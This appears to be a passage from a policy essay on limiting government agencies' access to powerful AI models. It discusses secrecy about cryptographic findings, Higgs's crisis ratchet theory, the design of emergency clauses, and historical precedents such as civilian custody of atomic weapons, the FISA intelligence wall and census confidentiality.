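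The public depends on experts, but many of them could not speak about the cryptographic findings. As Soghoian understands it, those who know the details are "sworn to secrecy" and risk losing access to the biggest event in their field if they talk. He wants the government to brief more cryptographers, let them explain the problem, and make NIST its public voice instead of the NSA. That would also help with oversight, because independent experts could judge whether the NSA's reasons for a pause made sense.

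### The case for secrecy and some limits on it

Publishing an attack on widely used encryption before anyone can replace that encryption would help criminals and foreign spies far more than defenders. Replacement takes years in some systems, and anyone who has stored intercepted messages can decrypt them later. Companies can do little more than fire or sue an employee who leaks such a secret, while the government can prosecute someone who leaks classified information. Clearances also let agencies tell companies who is attacking them.

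Secrecy can also weaken security. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, when some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind. That comparison is loose because the pause covers one subject, not model development in general. Still, if Chinese researchers find the same weaknesses, American defenders will have lost time they could have spent looking for more.

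A reasonable law would let officials classify details of an unrepaired weakness, but not the government's own conduct. Officials could classify the technical details of an attack for six months at a time, and each renewal would depend on how far the repair had progressed. They could not classify the agency's list of permitted tasks, the number of times it had received a company's findings or run that company's models, or the existence of a request to stop research. Executive Order 13526 already forbids classification to hide lawbreaking or prevent embarrassment, but the officials who might be embarrassed make the initial decision.

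NIST, CISA and the NSA should get the first look at a reported weakness at the same time. A deadline for warning the makers of affected products would work better than a law forbidding the NSA to use the weakness for spying, because such a ban would be hard to enforce and a flaw is of little use to a spy once everyone has fixed it.

*Egan* left room for Congress to allow review of clearance decisions. Congress could give AI researchers a right to written reasons and a hearing before a judge, who needs no clearance and could read secret evidence in private. A body outside the NSA should make the initial decision. Researchers who made a discovery before the government classified it should keep access to their own work, regardless of their citizenship, unless officials can show a specific risk.

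## The crisis ratchet theory and what it predicts

Any workable firewall needs an exception for emergencies, and the crisis ratchet theory gives a reason to expect that exception to outlast the emergency. According to the theory, government power grows in a crisis and only partly recedes afterwards. Statistical tests give the theory mixed support, and most of them measure spending, whereas a firewall concerns legal authority. The theory still helps in drafting an emergency clause because it explains why temporary powers persist.

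### Higgs's five stages

The economic historian Robert Higgs set out the theory in his 1987 book *Crisis and Leviathan*. He divides a crisis into five stages:

1. Before the crisis, government grows at its usual rate.
2. It expands suddenly when the crisis begins.
3. It stays at the new level while the crisis lasts.
4. It gives up much of what it gained, but not all.
5. It returns to its usual growth rate from a higher starting point.

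The theory therefore predicts a real retreat after the crisis, so finding one doesn't refute it. The crisis had a lasting effect only if government stays above the level that its earlier growth would have reached anyway. If it returns to that level, the effect was temporary.

Higgs cares more about the scope of a government's authority than about the size of its budget. Hiring more soldiers at market wages makes a government bigger, but drafting them also gives it a new power over its citizens.

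### Why the power stays

Higgs explains the expansion partly by hidden costs. In an emergency, people want quick action and know too little to judge the plans, so officials have unusual freedom to act. But voters notice taxes, so officials prefer to issue orders, whose costs are harder to count. A draft and price controls let a government get labor and goods for less than they are worth. Free access to an AI model would work the same way, since the developer would bear the cost and it would not appear in the government's budget.

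Several other mechanisms explain why the retreat is incomplete. New agencies know more about their programs than their critics do, and they acquire staff and clients who defend them. Court rulings from one crisis can also serve as precedents in the next. In 1917 the Supreme Court narrowly upheld a law that Congress had passed to avert a national rail strike, and in 1934 it relied on that decision when it let Minnesota postpone mortgage foreclosures.

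Higgs puts the most weight on changes in belief. People who live under emergency controls find that most of the disasters critics predicted don't happen. Some people benefit from the controls, and officials get better at running them, while nobody learns how to manage without them.

### The First World War

Higgs's *How War Amplified Federal Power in the Twentieth Century* (1999), published by FEE, a libertarian foundation, gives figures for World War I. In 1914 federal spending was less than 2 percent of national output. During the war the government took over the railroads and telephones, set up more than 5,000 mobilization bodies, and expanded the armed forces from under 166,000 people to four million. The national debt rose from $1.2 billion in 1916 to $25.5 billion in 1919.

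The draft ended with the armistice, and by the end of 1920 the government had scrapped most of its economic controls. Two wartime laws survived: the Espionage Act and the Trading with the Enemy Act, which let the president control dealings in gold and foreign currency. Sixteen years after Congress wrote the second law for a war with Germany, President Roosevelt used it in a banking crisis at home. In March 1933 he closed the country's banks, the first in a series of steps that took the United States off the gold standard. An emergency clause for AI could likewise sit unused for years and then serve a purpose its drafters never considered.

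### Tests of the theory

Long-run spending data only partly support the theory. Holcombe (1993), in *Are There Ratchets in the Growth of Federal Government Spending?*, examined US federal spending since 1800 and found apparent ratchets after the Civil War, both world wars and the Great Depression. When he adjusted for war-related spending and for the tendency of each year's spending to resemble the previous year's, only the ratchets associated with the First World War and the Depression were still clear. Both coincided with a change in the underlying growth of spending, so it is hard to tell how much of the increase the crises caused.

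Durevall and Henrekson (2010), in *The Futile Quest for a Grand Explanation of Long-run Government Expenditure*, used Swedish and British data from the early 1800s onwards to test whether government's share of the economy rises more in bad times than it falls in good ones. They found a short-lived effect between the wars and a stronger asymmetry in Britain after 1948, but the latter came from rapid spending growth in good times. They concluded that ratchets are not a general cause of government growth.

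Studies of shorter periods give the theory more support. Hercowitz and Strawczynski (2004), in *Cyclical Ratcheting in Government Spending*, estimated that recessions ratcheted spending up by about 2 percent of GDP in rich countries from 1975 to 1998. Granese, Pistoresi and Salsano (2024), in *Post-WWII Redistribution in the US*, examined increases and cuts in American defense spending separately, in both booms and downturns. When defense spending was cut during booms, payments to households and tax revenues rose and stayed higher, as the theory predicts. In downturns, payments rose with increases in defense spending instead, while revenues fell.

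Evidence on legal powers is more limited. *Autocratization by Decree* covers 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and finds that they were 75 percent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. This doesn't show that emergency powers caused the erosion, because the crisis itself may have caused it, and a leader who already plans to weaken democracy has a motive to declare an emergency.

*Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, 2022) classifies 115 of 853 emergency declarations, about 13 percent, as unlawful. Its definition includes emergencies that governments kept going past the constitutional limit but not lawful renewals, which are probably the more common kind of ratchet. Among 97 emergencies over domestic events, unlawful ones were more likely where the constitution allowed emergencies on more grounds. That is a reason to limit an AI clause to a single,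 narrow ground.

*Never Letting a Crisis Go to Waste* reports that COVID-related regulations grew by 0.41 percent between 2019 and 2020 and by 0.72 percent between 2020 and 2021. It calls this ratcheting, but the pandemic was still going on in 2021, so these figures can't show whether the rules outlived it.

### Critics and real retreats

Much of the criticism concerns the choice of cases. In a debate on Econlib (2014), an economics website, Tyler Cowen pointed out that Sweden stayed out of both world wars and still built a very large government. Others replied that the wars disrupted Sweden's economy anyway. One participant noted that the United States adopted its income tax amendment before the First World War, which suggests that government was already set to grow.

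Higgs complains in the Independent Institute's *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect* that economists treat his theory as a claim about spending "and nothing more." The complaint is fair, but a theory that also covers government authority is harder to refute, because nobody has a good long-run measure of that authority.

After 1945, the US armed forces shrank from about 12 million people to 1.6 million in two years, and most economic control agencies closed. But Hummel (2009) notes that federal spending as a share of the economy never fell back to its New Deal level, and that the Korean War and the Cold War then held it at about twice that level. Because the Korean War began within five years, nobody can know how far spending would otherwise have fallen.

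The intelligence reforms of the 1970s fit Higgs's theory less well. After a Senate investigation exposed decades of spying on Americans, Congress set up permanent intelligence committees and required warrants for national security wiretaps inside the country. The agencies lost powers they had long exercised, even though the Cold War was still going on. But the reforms followed public exposure, and an official's use of a secret AI model is much less likely to be exposed.

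The theory also assumes that the crisis ends. Hall and Yonk (2025) introduce a collection of papers on Higgs's work, one of which describes a ratchet between the United States and China, where each country's expansion is a crisis for the other. If officials see AI competition this way, an emergency exception might never reach the retreat stage.

### Three predictions for an AI firewall

| Prediction | What would count against it |
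|---|---|
| Officials first use the exception during a real attack, when it is easiest to defend | They get through a serious attack without it, or first use it when there is no attack |
| Temporary access becomes routine | Within a year of the attack, the agency's use of the model returns to its earlier level, and it stays there after later, smaller incidents |
| The agency that gained access argues for keeping it | The agency gives up access before the deadline, or tells Congress that it no longer needs it |

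If the first prediction comes true, that would be only weak evidence for the theory, because emergency exceptions are meant to be used in emergencies. The first use would still matter because it would set the precedent, and it would probably come in the most sympathetic case.

Agencies defend most of their powers with or without a crisis, so confirming the third prediction would be stronger evidence for the theory if people outside the agency changed their minds too. If developers and legislators who had opposed access came to regard it as normal, that would be the change in belief that Higgs describes.

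The second prediction is the real test of the theory. The FBI's Section 702 searches eventually fell far below their earlier level, but only after the changes to its software and rules. Testing the prediction for AI requires knowing how often the agency used the systems before the attack, so the logs have to start on the first day.

### Expiry dates

Emergency powers can outlast the expiry dates meant to end them. The USA PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed six weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001, set an expiry date of December 31, 2005, for 16 of its surveillance provisions. After two short extensions, Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006. It kept renewing the other two, along with a related power from 2004, until all three lapsed for good in March 2020. Investigators could still use them after that in cases that had begun earlier.

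This looks like a ratchet, but the expiry dates had some effect. One of the temporary provisions was Section 215, the basis of the NSA's phone-records program. When it was about to expire in 2015, two years after Edward Snowden revealed the program, supporters needed a new law to keep the provision, and reformers got an end to bulk collection in return. Reformers would have had much less leverage if the provision had been permanent.

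Section 702 shows how agencies argue for renewal. As the law neared expiry in June 2026, the government said that more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relied on information collected under it (McDaniel, 2026, *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*). The figure shows that the program is useful, but not that it needs all its current powers.

The power then lapsed for the first time, mostly for unrelated reasons. *Surveillance authority nears historic lapse as House deadlock meets intelligence leadership fight* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a failed House vote during a dispute over who should lead the intelligence agencies. Techdirt, in *FISA 702 Surveillance Authority Expires* (2026), blames President Trump for tying renewal to a voting bill. Collection could continue despite the lapse, so an expiry date in an AI charter should cut off the agency's technical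 access as well as its legal authority.

### The National Emergencies Act after Chadha

By the 1970s, many old emergency declarations were still in effect. President Truman declared one in 1950 over Korea, and the government later used it to justify sending troops to Vietnam, according to Good Authority, a political science website. In another retreat from emergency power, the National Emergencies Act of 1976 ended the powers that came from all such standing declarations, effective two years later, according to its text on govinfo.

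According to the watchdog group POGO, the Act also set three limits on new emergencies. An emergency would end after a year unless the president renewed it, Congress would regularly consider whether to end it, and Congress could end it at any time by a resolution the president could not veto.

In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), a deportation case, the Supreme Court removed the strongest limit. It held that Congress can override executive action only by passing a measure through both houses and presenting it to the president. The Niskanen Center, a think tank, argues that the ruling ended a whole system of controls from the 1970s. Congress now needs a two-thirds majority in each house to end an emergency that the president wants to keep. In 2019 it voted to end Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, but he vetoed the resolution and the House fell 38 votes short of overriding him.

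The yearly expiry date has done little to limit emergency powers, because the president who holds them also decides whether to renew them. The emergency President Carter declared over Iran in 1979 was still in force in 2025.

The proposed ARTICLE ONE Act would reverse the default. Under the version described in *Bill Would Require Congressional Approval of "National Emergencies"* (Aftergood, 2019), an emergency would end after 30 days unless Congress approved it. This is consistent with *Chadha*, because Congress would have to pass a measure only to continue the emergency. A June 2026 text from the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would end an emergency on the earliest of several possible dates.

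### Rising majorities

Bruce Ackerman, a constitutional scholar at Yale, wants emergency powers to become harder to renew over time. He wants to prevent what he calls, in *This Is Not a War*, the "permanent and broad-scale destruction of fundamental rights" after terrorist attacks. Under the plan he published in 2004, the executive could act alone for a week, or two if the legislature was not in session. A simple majority could then extend the emergency for two or three months. The next two months would require 60 percent, the two after that 70 percent, and any later period 80 percent.

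A growing minority could therefore end the emergency, and a president who expected to need its votes would have reason to use the powers carefully. Ackerman would also give opposition parties a majority on the oversight committees, with immediate access to all documents. He concedes that officials might declare more emergencies if there were a ready-made legal procedure for doing so.

The main votes on the PATRIOT Act give a rough idea of how hard these thresholds are to meet.

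| Law | House vote | Senate vote | Highest threshold met in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Act, 2001 | 357–66 (84%) | 98–1 (99%) | 80% |
| Renewal, 2005–06 | 251–174 (59%) | 89–10 (90%) | Simple majority |
| Extension, 2011 | 250–153 (62%) | 72–23 (76%) | 60% |
| Renewal with reforms, 2015 | 338–88 (79%) | 67–32 (68%) | 60% |

Under Ackerman's schedule, the temporary powers would have ended within months unless Congress had stayed as united as it was in October 2001. This is only an illustration, because some members would have voted differently if their votes had been decisive. But it suggests that the thresholds would be a real obstacle once the first shock had passed.

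### A worked emergency clause

The charter drafted earlier let the president suspend its bans for 14 days and required an act of Congress for any longer suspension. The following illustrative clause, which does not come from any bill, would replace that provision.

> (f)(1) During an attack on a covered model, the president may by written order let one named agency submit inputs to that model, despite paragraph (b)(1). The order must describe the attack and list the permitted kinds of input. All other bans remain in force.
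>
> (2) The order expires after 7 days, or after 14 if Congress is not in session when the order begins. The president may not use this power for more than 21 days in any year without Congress's approval.
>
> (3) Congress may extend the order by joint resolution for up to 60 days at a time. In each house, the first extension requires a majority of those voting, the second 60 percent, the third 70 percent and any later one 80 percent. If the president issues a new order within a year, its first extension requires the same majority as the last extension granted.
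>
> (4) The custodians shall ensure that the model stops accepting the agency's inputs when the order expires, even for investigations already under way. The agency shall then delete all outputs except findings about the attack.
>
> (5) The custodians shall send complete logs each day to a joint committee of Congress. The committee's chair and most of its members must come from outside the president's party.
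>
> (6) The agency shall pay the developer's full costs from its own budget and publish the total within 90 days.

Paragraph (6) addresses Higgs's point about hidden costs. Paragraph (4) closes the loophole that let investigators keep using expired PATRIOT Act powers.

If Congress is in session and every member votes, the schedule looks like this:

| Days since the order | Approval needed | House votes | Senate votes |
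|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | President alone | None | None |
| 8–67 | Majority | 218 | 51 |
| 68–127 | 60% | 261 | 60 |
| 128–187 | 70% | 305 | 70 |
| Each further 60 days | 80% | 348 | 80 |

One Congress cannot bind the next, so a later Congress could repeal the thresholds by ordinary law. But it would have to do so openly, and could not let the access continue by doing nothing.

A rising majority requirement also gives a small group a lot of power. After six months, 21 senators could end the agency's access during a live attack, perhaps to win a concession on something unrelated, as the fight over Section 702 suggests. The harm would be limited, because the agency would lose only its own use of the model. It could still monitor the network, share intelligence and help expel the intruders, and the developer could keep running the model in its own defense.

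The clause is weakest in the first week, when the president needs nobody's approval. An agency with a powerful model could find many flaws in foreign networks in that time. The list of permitted inputs forbids this, but the custodians would have to enforce it when everyone was most afraid of slowing the response.

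## Three earlier separations under crisis

The United States has several times let one body hold something sensitive while limiting how others could use it. Civilians held the atomic bombs that the military would drop, legal rules kept prosecutors from directing intelligence surveillance, and the Census Bureau kept people's answers from the police and the army. All three separations broke down after a war or an attack, and only the census rule was restored. A fourth, American custody of nuclear weapons on allied bases, has lasted more than sixty years, helped by guards and locks that the host countries did not control.

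### Civilian custody of the atomic bomb

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the country's atomic weapons to the Atomic Energy Commission, run by five civilians. The commission would build and store the bombs, and the military would drop them in a war. Supporters wanted such a destructive weapon under the control of civilians who answered directly to the president, and they expected scientists to cooperate more readily with civilians than with generals. The Act restrained the generals but not the president, who could order the commission to deliver weapons to the armed forces whenever he thought national defense required it.

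In June 1948 the Soviet Union blockaded Berlin. On July 21, Defense Secretary James Forrestal asked President Truman to transfer the whole stockpile, then about 50 bombs. Forrestal argued that divided responsibility could cause fatal confusion in an attack, and that troops had to know the weapons they would use. David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman, replied that the bomb was unlike other weapons because using it would have enormous political consequences. Truman refused. According to Forrestal's diary, Truman did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" deciding when to drop a bomb. He also told Forrestal that the coming election had influenced him and that they could revisit the question afterwards.

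By 1950, civilian custody already depended so heavily on soldiers that the commission could not have run its sites without them. *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), by the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy), describes a storage site where the commission had 11 employees and the military about 500.

The Korean War began that June. Bombs then had two parts, a large assembly of explosives and electronics and a small capsule of nuclear material that crews inserted before use. Truman could therefore give the military one part without the other. By the end of July, 89 assemblies were in Britain, while the commission kept the capsules in the United States. In April 1951 Truman gave the military nine complete bombs, which went to Guam. Gordon Dean, who had succeeded Lilienthal, heard of the military's request and called the White House,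 but Truman had already decided. At least one commissioner had come to consider civilian custody "an empty concept."

Most of the stockpile changed hands after the war.

| End of June | Weapons in the stockpile | In military custody | Military share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1951 | 438 | 9 | 2% |
| 1953 | 1,161 | 9 | 1% |
| 1955 | 2,280 | 781 | 34% |
| 1957 | 5,828 | 2,250 | 39% |
| 1959 | 12,305 | 8,337 | 68% |

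Wellerstein (2018), in *OASOD, “History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons”*, points out that censors removed the military's share from the published history, but that the government released some of the missing tables with a related study. The history itself puts the military's share after the 1959 transfer at about 82 percent, perhaps because it counts weapons that the commission had not yet delivered.

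President Eisenhower spread the weapons among bases and ships so that forces could use them quickly and a surprise attack could not destroy them all. In 1955 he still kept the largest, those above 600 kilotons (about forty times the Hiroshima bomb), in the commission's custody. The commission sent small teams to guard them on military bases and relied largely on military communications to reach those teams. After a practice alert exposed delays, Eisenhower approved the automatic transfer of all finished weapons in a declared emergency. By early 1957 military officers had replaced the civilian guards, so a base commander could hold a bomb on the commission's behalf and also be the person who would send it into battle.

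Eisenhower ended this arrangement in February 1959 by giving the military full custody of all the weapons at its bases and on its ships. By 1966 the commission was due to keep only about 1,800 finished weapons, or 6 percent of the stockpile. Its chairman, Glenn Seaborg, proposed giving those up too, which would cut 36 jobs and save $293,000 a year. President Johnson ordered the transfer in February 1967.

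The Korean War set the precedent for giving the military custody of nuclear weapons, but the commission lost most of its custody over the next sixteen years because of readiness drills, staffing problems and small savings. An AI custodian could lose its role in the same way, for example by letting the agency's engineers run its key service because they are already on site. New technology also weakened the commission, because newer bombs had their nuclear material sealed inside and left no separate capsule to withhold. Similarly, a custodian can prevent the use of an encrypted model by withholding the key only while the model stays encrypted.

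### Coded locks from 1962

By 1960 some American nuclear bombs in Europe were loaded on allied aircraft. Members of Congress who visited that year were alarmed to find a lone American sentry guarding some of them. Engineers at the American weapons laboratories then developed the permissive action link, a lock that keeps a crew from arming a weapon without the right code. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered these locks for the nuclear weapons assigned to NATO. Later versions disable the weapon after too many wrong codes.

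Higher commanders keep the codes and release them only on the president's authority, so the troops who store, move and guard a bomb cannot set it off without them. The locks restored some of the central control that the transfers had weakened, without returning any weapons to civilians.

A code lock on a nuclear weapon is effective only if access to the code is controlled. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, wrote that the Air Force had for years set the unlock codes of its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros so that nothing would slow a launch. The Air Force denied this. The Navy left such locks off its submarine missiles for decades because it feared that a crew might not receive the code in a war. The locks also did not restrain the president, whose order releases the codes.

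### The wall between intelligence and prosecution

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) created the court that approves surveillance of foreign powers and their agents. Investigators can get warrants from this court without meeting the usual requirements for a criminal search. To stop prosecutors from using FISA warrants to avoid those requirements, judges and the Justice Department read the Act as requiring that foreign intelligence be the "primary purpose" of the surveillance. If prosecutors appeared to be directing the surveillance, the FISA court might refuse to renew the warrant, or a trial judge might exclude the evidence.

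This became a pressing concern in 1994 after the arrest of Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow. FBI agents had consulted prosecutors so often during the investigation that officials feared a court would reject the evidence. Ames pleaded guilty, so no court ruled on it, but in July 1995 Attorney General Janet Reno issued rules for such contacts. *Legal Barriers to Information Sharing*, a staff study for the September 11 commission (Grewe 2004), reports that the rules required FBI agents on an intelligence case to tell the Justice Department's Criminal Division about signs of a serious crime. Prosecutors could give advice that kept a future trial possible, but they could not direct the investigation. The rules did not restrict sharing among FBI agents.

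In practice the wall was much stricter than Reno's rules required. The Justice Department office that prepared the warrant applications had asked to control all contact with prosecutors. Reno's rules rejected the request, but the office took control anyway and the FBI went along. The FBI's deputy director had already warned agents that unapproved contact was a "career stopper." In 1999 the department's inspector general found the rules "largely misunderstood and often misapplied."

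Fear of terrorism then strengthened the wall. In December 1999 the government wanted many new warrants to watch people linked to Osama bin Laden, whom prosecutors had already charged. The surveillance court approved them but said that anyone who wanted to share the results with prosecutors or with agents on the related criminal cases had to get its permission first. The NSA put similar restrictions on all its reports about bin Laden, because working out which ones needed them was too much trouble. After the court discovered errors in past applications, it made everyone who saw the material sign a form acknowledging the limits on sharing it.

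### What the wall cost before September 11

In August 2001, the FBI's Minneapolis office was investigating Zacarias Moussaoui, a flight student its agents suspected of planning a hijacking. Headquarters told the office not to open a criminal case, because that might make the surveillance court less willing to approve a search of his laptop. No law or rule required this. Headquarters then decided it lacked the evidence for an intelligence warrant, and nobody went back to ask for a criminal one.

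The other missed chance involved Khalid al Mihdhar, whom intelligence agencies had tracked to a meeting of suspected terrorists in Malaysia. In June 2001 an FBI analyst showed photographs of the meeting to agents investigating the bombing of an American warship, the USS *Cole*. She did not explain them, because the related NSA reports carried the sharing restrictions. In late August she learned that Mihdhar was in the United States and started a search. One of the *Cole* agents wanted to join it, but she told him that the wall forbade it and that he had to destroy his copy of her message. But she had already obtained permission to share the NSA's information with criminal agents.

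According to the 9/11 Commission, the agent replied angrily that someone would die one day and that, wall or no wall, the public would not understand. Two weeks later Mihdhar and his companion Nawaf al Hazmi helped hijack the plane that hit the Pentagon. The commission believed that detaining the two men could have derailed the plot. Nobody can know whether the *Cole* agent would have found them in time.

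Attorney General John Ashcroft blamed the 1995 rules when he testified in April 2004. Grewe rejects this, because the rules covered only what the FBI collected in its own intelligence investigations, and the information about Mihdhar came from other agencies. Former FBI director Louis Freeh acknowledged at the hearings that officials had used and interpreted the wall badly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fingers Point at an Intelligence ‘Wall’*. The Federation of American Scientists concluded that changing the law might not be the solution if the law was not the problem. But most experts considered new statutes essential, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Sharing Law Enforcement and Intelligence Information*.

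As Grewe concedes, the surveillance court would probably have blocked a serious reform before the attacks, so the experts have a point. But a new statute could not have helped an analyst who misread the permission she already had. An engineer at an agency that protects AI companies might similarly hold back a warning because it came from a restricted report. A charter should therefore list what staff may share as clearly as what they may not do, and give them someone to call for a binding answer within the hour.

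### How the wall came down

The PATRIOT Act of October 2001 required only that foreign intelligence be "a significant purpose" of the surveillance. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Justice Department then asked the surveillance court to drop the 1995 procedures in all cases. In May 2002 the court accepted most of the new rules but still barred prosecutors from directing intelligence surveillance.

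The government appealed to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review, which had never heard a case before. The court decided *In re Sealed Case* on November 18, 2002. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the judges ruled that FISA had never required the government to show that prosecution was not its primary purpose, even before the PATRIOT Act, and that the Act's new wording did not violate the Fourth Amendment. By that reading, the Justice Department had spent years enforcing a requirement that was not in the statute.

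The government was the only party to the case. Civil liberties groups could file briefs, but the Supreme Court refused to let one of them intervene to appeal. Congress never rebuilt the wall. Later limits on how the FBI searches Section 702 data address a similar worry by restricting how the data is used instead of restricting contact between officials.

### Census records in the Second World War

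A 1929 law made people's census answers confidential, because people may lie or refuse to reply if they fear their answers will be used against them. Within days of Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor on December 7, 1941, the Census Bureau produced tables about Japanese Americans. It later gave officials block-by-block counts that showed which neighborhoods Japanese Americans lived in, according to Scientific American's *The U.S. Census Bureau Gave Up Names of Japanese-Americans in WW II*. The government then forced about 120,000 people from their homes into camps.

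These tables contained no names, so they probably did not break the confidentiality rule. Kenneth Prewitt, who headed the Census Bureau from 1998 to 2001, makes this point in LAist's *Yes, the Census Bureau Helped Make the Japanese American Internment Possible*, but adds that officials learned from them which blocks to go to. The NSA's proposed first look at AI codebreaking results would get around a firewall in much the same way, without giving the agency access to the model weights.

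The protection for individuals lasted less than four months. On March 27, 1942, Congress passed the Second War Powers Act. The researchers Anderson and Seltzer explain that Section 1402 set aside census confidentiality and let the commerce secretary give other agencies individual records for use in the war. They told the Los Angeles Times (2007) that the Census Bureau had helped lobby for the law. An earlier director had opposed opening the records, but he retired in 1941 and his successor supported opening them.

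In August 1943 the Secret Service asked the Census Bureau for a list of all Japanese Americans in Washington, D.C., because of reported threats to President Roosevelt. The bureau supplied their names and addresses. Anderson and Seltzer found the correspondence in the Commerce Department's files; the bureau had no record of it. The known documents do not show that the bureau also supplied names for the removals on the West Coast.

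The wartime clause expired in 1947, and the old protection returned. According to Anderson, Congress removed most of the remaining authority to release individual records in 1976. The bureau kept denying the wartime disclosures, and proof of them came out only in 2007. Fordham University reported that the researchers concluded the bureau had broken no law but urged it to disavow its denials.

The restored rule later survived a crisis, at least for individual records. The PATRIOT Act gave investigators broad powers to demand business and other records, but in 2010 the Justice Department concluded that those powers did not override census confidentiality. The Census Bureau did again share tables. After September 11, it gave the Department of Homeland Security counts of Arab Americans by city and ZIP code, drawn from data that were already public.

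### Comparing the three

| | Atomic custody | Intelligence wall | Census confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier | Legal, and physical while the capsules were separate | Legal | Legal |
| Guardian | Atomic Energy Commission | Surveillance court and a Justice Department office | Census Bureau |
| First breach | Within weeks of the start of the Korean War | Within seven weeks of the attacks | Less than four months after Pearl Harbor |
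| Resistance | Worked against the generals while the president agreed | Lasted until the court of review overruled it | None by 1942 |
| Was the change lawful? | Yes, the original Act allowed it | Yes, Congress changed the law | Yes, Congress changed the law |
| What came back | Central control through coded locks | Other limits on use | The full legal protection |

All three changes were lawful, so tougher penalties for breaking the rules would not have saved any of these barriers. Truman used a power that the 1946 Act gave him, and Congress rewrote the other two rules. That supports limiting how long the president alone can keep the barrier open, as the emergency clause drafted earlier does.

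The wartime census clause expired and left the government with no lasting gain in power, which counts against the crisis ratchet theory. But Congress later made some of the PATRIOT Act's temporary provisions permanent, including its change to FISA. Unlike the campaign against terrorism, the war against Japan had a clear end.

A separation can end and its purpose still be served. Truman mainly wanted to keep the decision to use the bomb for himself, and no American officer is known to have detonated one without authority since the military took custody. Eisenhower, though, gave commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons in the air defense of the United States.

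These cases are famous because the barriers failed, and nobody investigates an agency for leaving records alone, so they probably make separations look weaker than they are. But some failures stay hidden, as the wartime census disclosures did for more than sixty years. Three cases from one country cannot show how often such barriers survive, but they do show some of the ways barriers fail.

### A separation that held

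In December 1957 NATO's leaders agreed to store American nuclear warheads in Europe for allied forces to use in a war. The allies would provide the storage sites, guard the perimeter and operate the planes and missiles, while American troops kept custody of the warheads. Under the Pentagon's rules, an ally should have needed "an act of force" to take a warhead without permission. By 1966 there were nearly 7,000 American warheads in Europe.

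The arrangement survived at least two crises. When Greece and Turkey, which both hosted American weapons, came close to war over Cyprus in 1974, the United States took its bombs off their aircraft. During a failed coup in Turkey in July 2016, the Turkish authorities cut the outside power to Incirlik, an air base widely reported to hold American bombs, and arrested its Turkish commander. There is no public evidence that anyone tried to take a weapon in either crisis, so neither tested the locks directly.

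The hosts had physical access to the bases, but they could not dismiss the American guards who held the warheads, change the American law that governed those guards or order anyone to release the codes. The United States could also take its weapons home. An American custodian would not have these protections against an American agency.

The Army's nuclear air defense missiles show that the same separation is harder to maintain inside the United States. From 1961, state National Guard crews operated some of the missiles, while about six regular soldiers at each site controlled the plug that armed the warhead. In January 1969, a new law made the Guard's technicians federal employees. By the end of February, the Joint Chiefs of Staff had asked to give the technicians custody of the warheads. The Chiefs later estimated that this would save about $2.2 million.
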